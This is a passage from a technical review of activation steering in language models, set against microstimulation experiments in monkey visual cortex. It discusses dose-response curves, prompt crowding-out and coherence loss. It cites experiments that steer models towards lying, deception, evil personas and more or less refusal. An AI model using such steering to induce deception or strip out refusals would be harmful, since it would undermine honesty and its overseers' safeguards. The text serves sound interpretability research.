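They steer this model with a difference of means between positive contexts, which belong to the target concept, and negative contexts, which don't. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. M(z) is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. It follows from the set-up that adding αv multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, after which the softmax rescales the results to sum to 1:

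P(z, steered) ∝ P(z, unsteered) × exp(αM(z))

Suppose the target concept is joy. The token "joyful" has M = 2 and an initial probability of 1%, "happy" has M = 1 and an initial probability of 9%, and every other token has M = 0.

| α | "joyful" | "happy" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% |

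(Some rows miss 100% because of rounding.)

Beyond a certain strength, steering makes "happy" less likely, even though the word belongs to the target concept. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering raises that average. At α = 2.25 it reaches 1, the M of "happy", and the probability of "happy" starts to fall while that of "joyful" continues to rise.

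Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in their model. As α increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that it keeps rising for the tokens with the highest M and keeps falling for those with the lowest. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. The position of each peak depends on the context, so the best strength varies with the prompt. It lies in the range where the target tokens have gained probability but one or two of them have not yet crowded out the rest.

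#### The concept as a whole

In the example, the joint probability of the two joy tokens rises from 10% to 97% without ever falling. By the second theorem, the probability of the target concept generally behaves this way, and it follows a sigmoid function of a rescaled α, where the rescaling depends on the context. In the example, the log-odds of joy rise by 1.2 between α = 0 and α = 1 but by 1.8 between α = 3 and α = 4, because "joyful", the more responsive token, makes up a growing share of the concept. The steps would be equal, and the curve perfectly logistic, if all the joy tokens shared one value of M and all the other tokens shared another.

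Among concepts other than the target, those whose tokens have the lowest M become steadily less probable as the strength increases. For concepts with neither the highest nor the lowest M, the probability goes to zero at extreme strengths under the theorem's formula, although the accompanying text describes it as returning to its unsteered value. In an earlier theory, Park, Choe and Veitch predicted that the probability of off-target concepts would stay constant. Taimeskhanov's group suspects that different assumptions and definitions explain the disagreement, and accepts that the probability of a real concept nearly at right angles to the steering vector may well stay unchanged.

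#### The average loss

The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the average of −log P(actual next token), so lower is better. For small α, steering increases it by

½ × (average variance of M) × α²

where the variance is over the tokens that the model might produce in each context. The formula has no term proportional to α. Perfect training has put the model at a minimum of the loss, and at the bottom of a valley a small step in any direction barely changes the height.

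In the joy example, a push of α = 0.1 raises the concept's log-odds by about 0.11 and the loss in that context by about 0.0006. Doubling the push doubles the change in log-odds and quadruples the change in loss, so a researcher can change a behaviour measurably while the average loss hardly moves. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the push resembles anything the model does naturally, since a small push in an arbitrary direction would leave the loss just as flat.

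### Eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion. They built steering vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, using 500 positive and 500 negative texts for each. In the main experiments, they added the vector at a middle layer, at every token position of the prompt.

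The prediction about the loss was the most accurate. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model. It levelled off at very large α, where the small-push formula no longer applies.

As predicted, most of the plotted tokens rose in probability and then fell, and a few rose throughout. The choice of tokens limits this test a little. Each plot shows only the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200, so a token that peaked early and then vanished would not appear. Many of the eight fit the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, though fewer did when the vector was added at an early layer.

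In theory, the tokens with the highest M should dominate at large α. In the real models, they did when the vector was added at the final layer, but generally not when it was added at an intermediate layer. This makes sense if later layers transform the vector, because the simplified model describes only the direct route from the added vector to the output.

The predicted sigmoid for concepts appeared less reliably. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts at each strength and had another language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether each completion expressed the concept. Most curves in the main experiments looked sigmoidal, but the researchers call the prediction only "partially verified" over the full set of models, layers and concepts. The curves for harder concepts such as lying were messier than those for joy.

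Some of the irregularity came from the measurement. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. At low strengths the model produced words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed much of the early rise. In other cases, punctuation became the most probable token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated.

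Counting completions can also hide a real change. If a stronger vector raises a concept's frequency tenfold, from 0.01% of completions to 0.1%, a sample of 384 completions would probably contain no instance of it at either strength. So the strength at which a behaviour first "appears" depends partly on how many completions the researcher reads.

### Steering combined with evidence in the prompt

The MT experimenters varied the motion and the current in the same experiment, so they could express the effect of the current as an amount of motion. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* is the closest counterpart for language models. It mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B, with examples in the prompt in place of the moving dots.

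The researchers asked the model whether statements were something it would say, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 similar questions, all with the answers that a certain persona would give. The five personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The more examples a prompt contains, the more likely a model is to continue in the persona. The researchers combined 25 numbers of examples with 33 strengths, positive and negative, of a difference-of-means vector for the persona, and used 100 random sequences of examples for each combination.

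The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. A vector that only made "Yes" more likely would therefore match the persona's answer more often on the first half and less often on the second. The MT experiments had a similar safeguard because the preferred direction varied from site to site.

Let P be the probability of the persona's answer after N examples. With the letters changed to match those used here, the fitted formula is

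log[P / (1 − P)] = L₀ + γNᵖ + aα

L₀ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. The middle term is the evidence from the prompt, and because its exponent p is less than 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The last term is the effect of steering, which adds a to the log-odds per unit of α, however many examples there are.

This has the same form as the equation for the dots, logit P = bc + k, in which the current was equivalent to k/b percentage points of motion. Here the push adds aα and the weight of the evidence is γ, so the equivalent evidence is

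s = aα/γ

in units of Nᵖ. To convert s into a number of examples, one has to know how many the prompt already contains. Take the made-up values L₀ = −4, γ = 1, p = ½ and a = 1. Without steering, the persona's answer reaches 50% after 16 examples, because √16 = 4. The number changes with α as follows.

| α | Examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| −1 | 25 |
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |

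Each step in α has the same value of s, but the number of examples it replaces depends on how many the model has already seen. A push with α = 1 is worth one example to a model that has seen none, because √0 + 1 = √1. It is worth nine more examples to a model that has seen 16, because √16 + 1 = √25. A statement like "this vector is worth ten examples" therefore means little unless it includes how many examples the model had already seen.

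#### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to results at some steering strengths and predicting the results at others. Across the five personas, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The correlation was nearly the same for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It was 0.96 in a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news, and 0.87 for traits that models already tend to show.

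Because the probabilities run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, a formula that got only the general shape right could correlate this strongly with them and still be systematically wrong. A more demanding test is to predict the number of examples at which the probability of the persona's answer reaches 50%. On that test, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

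The additive rule has limits. It describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts. The main analysis covers only strengths at which the effect still rises steadily, between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. The researchers had to search each model for the layer where steering worked best, and in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

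#### Evidence or prior belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* interprets the formula in Bayesian terms. In Bayesian reasoning, the log-odds of a hypothesis equal its log-odds before any evidence (the prior) plus the weight of the evidence. On this account, the examples are evidence that the persona is the right one, and steering changes the prior.

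The MT experimenters interpreted the same equation differently. They took the constant k to be additional evidence of motion, and treated a standing preference for one answer as a rival explanation that they had to exclude. Both readings predict the same curves, since aα is a constant whether one groups it with L₀ or with γNᵖ. In the monkey, the experimenters distinguished the two by moving the dots out of the receptive field and by measuring response times. The model experiments included no comparable tests. "Steering changes the prior" is a reasonable way to describe a shift that doesn't depend on the number of examples, but the data don't show that the model stores a prior and that the vector alters it.

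### Midpoint, slope and ceiling

Researchers often want to compare two dose-response curves, for example to see whether a vector works equally well in two settings. Many curves fit a logistic form with four parameters:

R(α) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−a(α − m)))

R is the rate of the behaviour. The floor is the rate the curve approaches when the push is weak or negative, and the ceiling is the highest rate the push can produce. The midpoint m is the strength at which the rate is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. The slope a determines how steeply the curve rises.

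Pharmacologists similarly distinguish potency from efficacy. A more potent drug reaches half of its maximum effect at a lower dose, while a more efficacious one has a higher maximum effect. A steering vector can also be more potent in one setting than in another but have the same maximum effect in both.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares steering in ordinary chat with steering in an agent, where the model works on a task over several turns and can call tools. The experiment used dummy tools with fixed replies. The vectors came from chat prompts and made models refuse requests either more or less often. An earlier paper by Pinto had summarised each model by a ratio, the vector's effect in the agent divided by its effect in chat at the same strength. A ratio above 1 would mean that the agent setting amplifies steering, and a ratio below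 1 would mean that it weakens steering.

When Pinto measured full curves, the ratio of the effect in the agent to the effect in chat depended on the steering strength. For Llama-3.1-8B, steered towards refusal, it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108. The lowest ratio alone would suggest that steering barely works in the agent, and the highest that it works slightly better there than in chat. The curves are simpler to compare by their ceilings and midpoints. The ceilings were almost equal, and the midpoint was 5.85 in the agent and 4.84 in chat, so the agent needed about 21% more strength to reach half of the maximum effect.

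We can illustrate how this happens with two logistic curves that have Pinto's midpoints. For simplicity, we assume that both have a floor of 0, a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 2.

| α | Chat | Agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 2% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 58% | 15% | 0.27 |
| 6 | 91% | 57% | 0.63 |
| 7 | 99% | 91% | 0.92 |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The two columns of rates differ only by a shift of about one unit of α. At low strengths the chat curve has started to rise and the agent curve hasn't, so the ratio is small. At high strengths both are at the ceiling and the ratio is 1. A pure shift like this one can't take the ratio above 1, so the measured 1.108 means the real curves also differ in some other way. Pinto found that the two curves were not exact copies of each other in three of the five combinations of model and behaviour that he could analyse fully.

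In all five, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so a ratio near 1 at one strength does not show that a vector transfers to the agent almost unchanged. Two models can also have nearly equal ratios when their midpoints shift in opposite directions. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 53, but Llama's midpoint was higher in the agent than in chat, while Qwen's fell from 33.0 to 20.6.

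Changes in the midpoint are also hard to compare directly between models, because the units of α differ. Gemma-3-12B's midpoint fell by 886 from chat to the agent and Qwen2.5-7B's by about 12, but each model reached half of the effect in the agent at about 62% of the strength it needed in chat.

#### Why a midpoint might move

The midpoint can rise even if the vector is as effective as before. In the formula for steering with examples, the log-odds are zero when α = −(L₀ + γNᵖ)/a. The midpoint therefore changes if a changes, or if the prompt makes the behaviour more or less likely before any steering.

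Pinto tested some simple explanations of this kind. The residual stream was 86% to 91% as long in the agent as in chat, so a given push was proportionally larger in the agent. That should lower the midpoint in every model, but Llama's rose. The unsteered activations also pointed along the steering vector to different degrees in the two settings. A calculation that accounted for this predicted that Llama's midpoint would be about 40% lower in the agent, but it was about 21% higher. The cause of the shift remains unknown.

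The evidence for Llama's shift is also fragile. It was the only clear case of a higher midpoint in the agent among the combinations that passed Pinto's checks. (He excluded a larger apparent shift in OLMo-2-7B because the output had broken down.) In the main analysis, the 95% interval for the difference between Llama's midpoints was 0.78 to 1.27. Under a stricter rule about which strengths to count, it was −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. Pinto chose the questions and reviewed the work, but an autonomous AI research loop wrote the advance plans for the experiments, ran them and scored the results. The argument against the ratio depends little on any of this, because it follows from the shape of the curves and would hold in the other four combinations without Llama.

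### What a curve adds to a sufficiency claim

A researcher who tests a steering vector at a single strength can only say that this strength produced the behaviour. A curve shows the whole range of strengths that produce it, and the smallest effective addition can then be compared with the natural range of activations. The curve also helps explain why a vector has no effect at, say, α = 2. The vector may be useless, α = 2 may be far below the midpoint of the curve, or the behaviour may already be at its maximum without steering.

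However, the shape of the curve is weak evidence about how steering works. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no layers after the steering point that could use the altered activation as information in further computation. It still produces a sigmoid for the concept, a rise and fall for most tokens and a U-shaped loss. Finding the same curves in a real model therefore can't show whether its later layers use the vector.

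Equivalent evidence also doesn't show whether the examples normally work through the same direction because, as with the current in MT, it describes only the effect on the answer. If the examples do work through that direction, adding more of them should move h along v by an amount that matches their effect on the answer.

An exploratory experiment in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* suggests that the relation is more complicated. The researchers built steering vectors for the psychopathic persona from prompts that contained examples, and compared them with the usual vector, which is built from prompts without examples. Adding examples to the prompts abruptly changed the vector's direction, and the new vectors had a weaker effect than the usual vector of the same length. The researchers found this counterintuitive and cannot yet explain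 it.

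## Strengths beyond the natural range and the loss of coherent output

With both methods, a strong enough intervention damages more than the behaviour it targets. A strong current and a large coefficient cause this damage in different ways, so the two kinds of failure support different conclusions.

The early MT experiments used a current of 10 microamperes. Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome (1993), in *Microstimulation in visual area MT: effects of varying pulse amplitude and frequency*, raised it to as much as 80. At 80 microamperes, the bias towards the preferred direction usually shrank or vanished, and the monkeys often became less accurate. If more current simply added more evidence for the preferred direction, the bias should have grown.

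By contrast, stimulation at a higher rate of 500 pulses per second, with the current still at 10 microamperes, continued to favour the direction that the cells preferred. Moving the electrode tip by about 100 micrometres could abolish the effect.

### How far a current reaches

Current weakens as it spreads through tissue, so a cell further from the tip needs a stronger pulse to fire. A common approximation is that the necessary current grows with the square of the distance. A current I then directly excites cells within a radius of

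r = √(I / K)

where K is a constant for the tissue. Hao, Riehle and Brochier (2016), in *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex*, give K as 1,292 microamperes per square millimetre. The volume of excited tissue grows faster than the current, as the following figures show.

| Current (µA) | Radius (µm) | Volume relative to 10 µA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 1 |
| 20 | 124 | 2.8 |
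| 40 | 176 | 8 |
| 80 | 249 | 23 |

The constant comes from motor cortex, but the distance in the first row is close to the 85 micrometres that the MT experimenters assumed for their current. The distance in the last row can explain why the bias vanished. In the electrode track described earlier, stimulation at two sites 250 micrometres apart biased a monkey in opposite directions. At 80 microamperes, an electrode at either site would have directly excited cells almost as far away as the other site.

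On the race account of the monkey's decision, a current that adds the same number of spikes to upward-preferring and downward-preferring cells produces no bias, because the difference between the two groups' spike counts stays the same. It still adds activity unrelated to the dots, which would make the monkey less accurate.

Cells also excite one another, so a pulse affects cells it doesn't reach directly. Hao's group stimulated through one electrode at a time in a grid of 96 and recorded from the rest while two monkeys sat quietly. Single pulses, usually of 40 microamperes, could evoke spikes up to 4 millimetres away. The response weakened exponentially with distance, and brief excitation was typically followed by longer inhibition.

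In *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation*, Wu, Ardeshirpour and colleagues (2023) imaged calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire, in the cortex of anaesthetised mice. Cells within 100 micrometres of the electrode responded to currents as low as 10 microamperes, while cells 800 micrometres away needed about 80. At 20 microamperes, the strongest responses were within 100 micrometres of the electrode, but above 60 microamperes they were about 200 to 300 micrometres away, so most of the activity was no longer at the electrode tip.

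These distances are much larger than the square law predicts. Part of the gap may come from indirect excitation, and part from the method of measurement. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* (2017), which examines the retina, points out that calcium imaging can miss single spikes. Experimenters who rely on it may therefore use stronger pulses than they need, which excite more tissue. Recording from only a few cells can instead underestimate the spread, because it can miss distant cells that fired.

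Current also excites axons, the long fibres that carry spikes, including those that only pass near the electrode on their way elsewhere. The excited cells therefore don't form a neat sphere around the tip, and the cells these passing axons belong to may be tuned quite differently from those at the tip. *Selective recruitment of cortical neurons by electrical stimulation* (2019) simulated a pulse from an electrode on the surface of the cortex, using the shapes of 561 real cells, and found that the probability of activation also depended on cell type. Even a weak current therefore produces a pattern of activity that a sensory stimulus might never produce.

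### Pictures of an unnatural state

An experiment with light instead of current gives some idea of what such a pattern looks like to a monkey. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) used a virus to make neurons in inferior temporal cortex sensitive to light, so that an implanted LED could excite about a cubic millimetre of tissue. They chose light partly because it avoids exciting axons that only pass through the area.

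Two monkeys looked at a picture that changed briefly in the middle of every trial. On half of the trials the LED came on during the change, and the monkeys had to report whether it had. Software tracked which changes the monkeys mistook for stimulation and generated new variants of them over several rounds. With the changes that fooled them most often, the monkeys reported stimulation on about 70% of the trials without stimulation, even though they lost a drink for each mistake, compared with roughly 3% to 6% for random changes.

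The winning pictures therefore approximate what stimulation looked like to the monkeys, and most of them look odd. Using an object-recognition network, Shahbazi's group classed only 3 of 20 as natural images. Brighter light produced winning pictures that differed more from the original. Stimulating one site had no constant visual effect, since the objects it seemed to add to different pictures were no more alike than those added by stimulating different sites.

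The count of 3 in 20 depends on the scoring rule and on the picture generator, which changed pictures by mixing in features of other classes of object and so could easily produce unnatural ones. The experiment still suggests that an intervention can push a brain into an unusual state without disabling it, since the monkeys detected the stimulation correctly on about 90% of trials once they had learned to ignore ordinary changes in the picture.

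### Measuring how unnatural a push is

In a language model, researchers can measure directly how far a push goes beyond what ordinary text does. One measure compares the length of the push with the median change between ordinary inputs:

length ratio = |αv| / median |h(x′) − h(x)|

Here x and x′ are two ordinary prompts that differ in the relevant respect, such as a polite and a rude version of the same request. A ratio of 1 means the steering vector is as long as a typical natural change. Researchers have measured steering vectors 26 and 77 times as long as the natural change.

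The other measure asks how far along the steering direction the activation ends up. Let u be v scaled to length 1, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of h · u over ordinary text. Then

z = [(h + αv) · u − μ] / σ

is the position of the steered activation in standard deviations. Few ordinary activations would lie beyond 3 or 4 if they followed a bell curve.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 along each of 4,096 directions. Two unrelated activations then differ by about 90 in length, because small differences along thousands of directions add up. A push of length 9 along v is only a tenth of that, but it moves the activation 9 standard deviations along v, further than ordinary text would take it. Conversely, if two versions of a request differ by a length of only 1 while h · u has a standard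 deviation of 10 over ordinary text, a push of length 10 has a length ratio of 10 but moves the activation by only one standard deviation.

A researcher should therefore report both, and say which natural change is the reference. Even a z near 0 does not show that the whole vector is natural, because the new value along v may never occur together with the other values in h.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measure steering strength in natural units. They collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and scale v so that α = 1 equals the distance between the two averages along the steering direction. If the averages are 4 standard deviations apart, adding v moves a typical dishonest activation to the honest average, but it moves a typical honest activation 4 standard deviations beyond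 that average. A fixed push therefore overshoots most on activations that need no correction.

Herbster's group compared this fixed push with two methods that change an activation only if it isn't already on the honest side of a boundary. One moves the activation to a chosen value along the steering direction, measured in standard deviations from the honest average. The other reflects it across the boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, under a system prompt that told the model to deceive, all three methods raised honesty scores to between about 62 and 77 out of 100. The fixed push reduced general capabilities the most and made the model repeat itself far more in longer conversations.

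The two selective methods also intervene on fewer tokens, so the comparison cannot show whether any benefit comes from the natural units, through a smaller overshoot, or from less steering overall. The researchers chose settings partly for preserving coherence, which partly explains the coherence scores of 87 to 89 at the best settings.

A simpler correction is to divide the strength by the length of h. Pinto tried this on the strengths at which vectors reached half of their maximum effect in chat. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the largest of these strengths was 479 times the smallest before the correction and 22 times after it. Without Gemma-3-12B, the corrected values differed by a factor of 2.7. The correction therefore removes most of the difference in scale, but pushes of equal relative length can still differ in effectiveness.

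### How a large push crowds out the prompt

Most transformers do not pass h directly to the attention and MLP steps. They first normalise it, which means that they rescale it to a standard length. (The common variants also adjust individual coordinates, and some subtract the mean, but the rescaling matters most here.) After steering, the next step receives roughly

(h + αv) / |h + αv|

Because the normalised vector has a fixed length, a larger contribution from v means a smaller one from h. If h and v have equal length and are at right angles, then by Pythagoras h + αv is √(1 + α²) times as long as h. After normalisation, the part that came from the prompt is therefore 1/√(1 + α²) times as long as it would be without v.

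| α | Prompt's share | Steering vector's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

(The squares of the two shares add up to 1, not the shares themselves.)

The difference between two prompts' activations shrinks by the same factor, so at α = 10 the next layer receives a difference only a tenth of its usual size. The information is still in the residual stream, but the components that use it were trained on inputs in which the difference was ten times as large.

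Real steering vectors are usually shorter than h. For the Qwen3 vectors that Wu, Zhao and Chen measured, a coefficient of about 4 to 8 would correspond to α = 1 in the table.

Later layers have little chance of correcting a very large push. Each of them reads a normalised vector, so the size of its own output stays within limits however large αv becomes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this fact to prove what happens in the limit. Let LN stand for the normalisation and W for the matrix that converts the final vector into a score for each token. If the researcher steers every position, then as α goes to plus or minus infinity the scores approach

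LN(±v)Wᵀ

The prompt does not appear in this expression, so the probabilities for the next token are the same for every prompt and depend only on v and the model's output matrix. This also explains why the loss in their experiments levelled off at extreme strengths, since a prediction that does not depend on the text cannot get worse as α increases. If the researcher keeps steering as the model writes, each new token comes from the same distribution as the one before. A model that always picks the most probable token would then repeat one token indefinitely.

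The theorem describes a limit and does not give the strength at which text breaks down. Output may become unreadable at much lower strengths for other reasons, for instance because an MLP responds strangely to inputs unlike those in its training. One test is to add a random vector of the same length as v. If it is also nearly at right angles to h, it crowds out the prompt just as much as v does. If the text stays readable with the random vector but breaks down with v, crowding out cannot be the whole explanation.

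### What happens to the text

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and imitations of public figures. They added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

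As the steering coefficient increased, trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients. Scores for some formatting habits kept rising, perhaps because an incoherent answer can still contain many dashes.

Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with around 80 and about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. The steering averages depend on which coefficients were included, so they don't show how well steering works at its best setting. The low relevance fits the crowding-out account, and Bas and Novak observe that steered models often stopped addressing the question and produced only the steered behaviour.

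The paper is less clear about which behaviours steer well. It reports that personas such as pirates and vegans reached higher peaks than personality traits in the coefficient experiment, but in its later comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 and personas 67.1. In a test with the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples tolerated larger coefficients. A plausible reason is that averaging over more examples removes accidental differences from v, so less of each push goes towards them.

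In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) also measured accuracy, because a readable answer can still be wrong. They used Auto Steer, a commercial tool that takes a description of a behaviour and chooses which internal features to change and by how much. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into many separately adjustable parts. They gave two Llama models 171 multiple-choice exam questions under 14 instructions, such as to be funny or concise.

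| | Behaviour (0–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, behaviour requested in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| 8B model, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| 70B model, behaviour requested in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| 70B model, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Requesting the behaviour in the prompt did not reduce accuracy compared with asking the plain question, so the behaviours themselves probably did not cause the drop in accuracy. The clearest case was the instruction to be educational. With Auto Steer, it reduced the 8B model's accuracy from 66% to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options.

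Across individual answers, coherence and accuracy correlated at about 0.30 in both models. The least coherent answers were correct 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent 70% to 90% of the time. The correlation is modest, accounting for only about 9% of the variation. Some of it also follows from the scoring, because answers that never stated a choice in the required format counted as wrong, and these were often incoherent. The experiment used one automatic choice of strength, so it doesn't show how the loss of coherence and accuracy grows as strength increases.

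### A curve fitted across a collapse

A curve that can only rise or only fall will misdescribe a behaviour that rises and then disappears. Pinto found an extreme example when he steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusing requests, using the earlier comparison between chat and an agent with tools.

In the agent, the measured response reached 0.995, close to the top of the scale, at a strength of 30, but only 23% of the outputs were coherent by then. At 43, the next strength tested, the response fell to almost zero (−0.005) and 1% of the outputs were coherent.

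Pinto's analysis fitted a four-parameter logistic curve, which can rise or fall but cannot do both. In the agent, refusal rose and then collapsed, and the fit followed the collapse, giving a descending curve with a midpoint of 37.1, roughly where the response vanished. In chat, the curve rose normally and had a midpoint of 16.7. The resulting shift of +20.4 had the wrong sign because it compared the onset of refusal in chat with its collapse in the agent. It would mean that the agent needed more than twice as much steering as chat did, but the measured responses first crossed the halfway level at a strength 3.6 lower in the agent than in chat.

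Pinto excluded this result, even though it was the largest positive shift in his data and would have supported his claim that shifts go both ways. He doesn't treat −3.6 as correct either, because so much of the output had broken down. Above some strength, the difference between agent and chat is no larger with the real vector than with random vectors of the same length, and he rejects any combination whose midpoint lies above that strength. This rule rejected two of eight combinations. The fitted shift and the observed crossing disagreed in sign in those two and agreed in the other six. Eight cases are too few to establish how reliable the rule is, but Pinto had settled on it before anyone made that comparison.

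### Two ways to fail

In microstimulation, a larger current also reaches cells with other preferences, so the extra spikes no longer favour one direction. Raising the coefficient α in activation addition lengthens the added vector αv without changing its direction, but the next normalisation then scales down the rest of the activation more.

The psychometric function makes the difference visible. Suppose the researcher steers just before the final normalisation, and a single direction in the output separates two answers. Let c be the evidence in the prompt, b its weight and k the effect of one unit of the vector, with h and v again of equal length and at right angles. If the evidence changes h without changing its length or its position along v, then

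logit P = (bc + kα) / √(1 + α²)

Take k = 3 and compare a prompt that favours the steered answer (bc = 2) with one that opposes it (bc = −2).

| α | P with opposing prompt | P with favourable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 67% | 97% |
| 4 | 92% | 97% |
| 10 | 94% | 96% |

The bias stops growing, while the influence of the prompt keeps shrinking. At α = 10 the model gives the steered answer almost regardless of the prompt. A monkey under high current also becomes less sensitive to the dots, but its bias shrinks as well, so in the extreme case it would be guessing. The equivalent evidence, kα/b, keeps growing in proportion to α, so it can't be used to detect the model's failure.

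When a model has to choose between two answers, losing the prompt's context means it keeps giving the same answer whatever the prompt says. Losing context does more damage to written text, because nearly every word has to fit the words before it, and the output becomes repetitive or turns into gibberish.

This contrast is clearest at the site of the intervention. Later layers may change the direction of a large αv, and v can contain unwanted differences between the two sets of texts used to compute it. Those differences may be too small to affect the output at low strength, but scaling v up can make them large enough to do so. The observed effect would then look much like that of a current reaching the wrong cells.

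#### Is the coefficient more like pulse frequency?

An experimenter who raises the pulse rate instead of the current stimulates roughly the same cells near the electrode and tries to make them fire more often. As a first approximation, then, increasing the coefficient on a fixed vector is more like raising the pulse rate than raising the current. Murasugi and colleagues found that the bias remained specific at 500 pulses per second, which fits this comparison.

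But neurons do not fire in proportion to the pulse rate. In the mice Wu and colleagues studied, responses were usually strongest between 50 and 100 pulses per second and weaker above that. At high rates, many cells responded when the stimulation began, but their responses then faded. Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin's *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex* (2018) found that in anaesthetised rats, the sustained response to high-frequency stimulation was weaker and covered a smaller area than the response to low-frequency stimulation. *Activation and depression of neural and hemodynamic responses* (2024) similarly found that lower frequencies activated the visual cortex of mice more strongly.

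None of these studies measured MT in a monkey making a decision, and Wu's group stimulated for ten seconds at a time, whereas the dots in the MT task lasted a second or two. The studies do not contradict the MT result, because a bias can stay specific to a direction without growing in proportion to the pulse rate. They do limit the analogy, because doubling α exactly doubles the added vector, while doubling the pulse rate may add fewer spikes than expected or even reduce the response.

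### What collapse means for results at lower strength

Results at a lower strength can still be valid when output collapses at a higher one. In MT, the failure at 80 microamperes does not invalidate the bias found at 10. It even supports the usual explanation of that bias, because an effect that depends on a small group of similarly tuned cells should disappear when the current spreads to cells with all preferences.

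Steering results can survive for a similar reason. Pinto fully analysed five combinations of model and behaviour, each in chat and in the agent, and checked whether the vector reached half of its effect before the output lost half of its coherence. It clearly did in nine of the ten cases. In those cases, a researcher can measure a substantial part of the effect while most of the text is still readable.

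If a behaviour disappears at high strength, that is also poor evidence that the vector is unrelated to it. The OLMo model stopped refusing at a strength of 43 because it had nearly stopped producing coherent text. An experimenter who tested only that strength might have concluded that the vector was useless. Similarly, one who stimulated MT only at 80 microamperes might have concluded that the area contributes little to judgements of motion direction.

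Readable output does not show that an intervention's strength is within the natural range. Text can remain fluent while an activation lies many standard deviations outside its usual range along v, and the monkeys with LEDs in their cortex performed well while apparently seeing things that no ordinary picture would show them. Checking for coherence can detect gross damage, but showing that an effect occurs at natural strength requires measuring the activations separately.

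Discarding unreadable outputs before counting successes can inflate the success rate. Suppose a vector makes 80 of 100 answers unreadable, and the remaining 20 all show the target behaviour. The success rate is 100% among the readable answers but 20% among all answers. The readable answers may also be unusual, since short stock phrases such as refusals could be easier to produce intact than long explanations. Reporting the share of readable answers at each strength, together with the success rate among all answers, lets a reader see whether the rate rises because more answers show the behaviour or because more of the other answers are discarded.

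## Whether the effect belongs to the chosen direction

Adding any long vector to the residual stream changes what the later layers compute. A model may therefore refuse a request because the addition disrupted its computation, even if the vector has nothing to do with refusal. To test for this, researchers repeat the experiment with control vectors, which resemble the steering vector v in some respects but not in others.

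### Control vectors

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random vector | Any push of this size produces the behaviour |
| Vector from shuffled texts | Any push along directions in which texts commonly differ produces it |
| Vector for another concept | Any meaningful change in topic or style produces it |
| Reversed vector, −v | Only the size of the push matters |
| Same vector at another layer | The vector acts directly on the output, wherever the researcher adds it |

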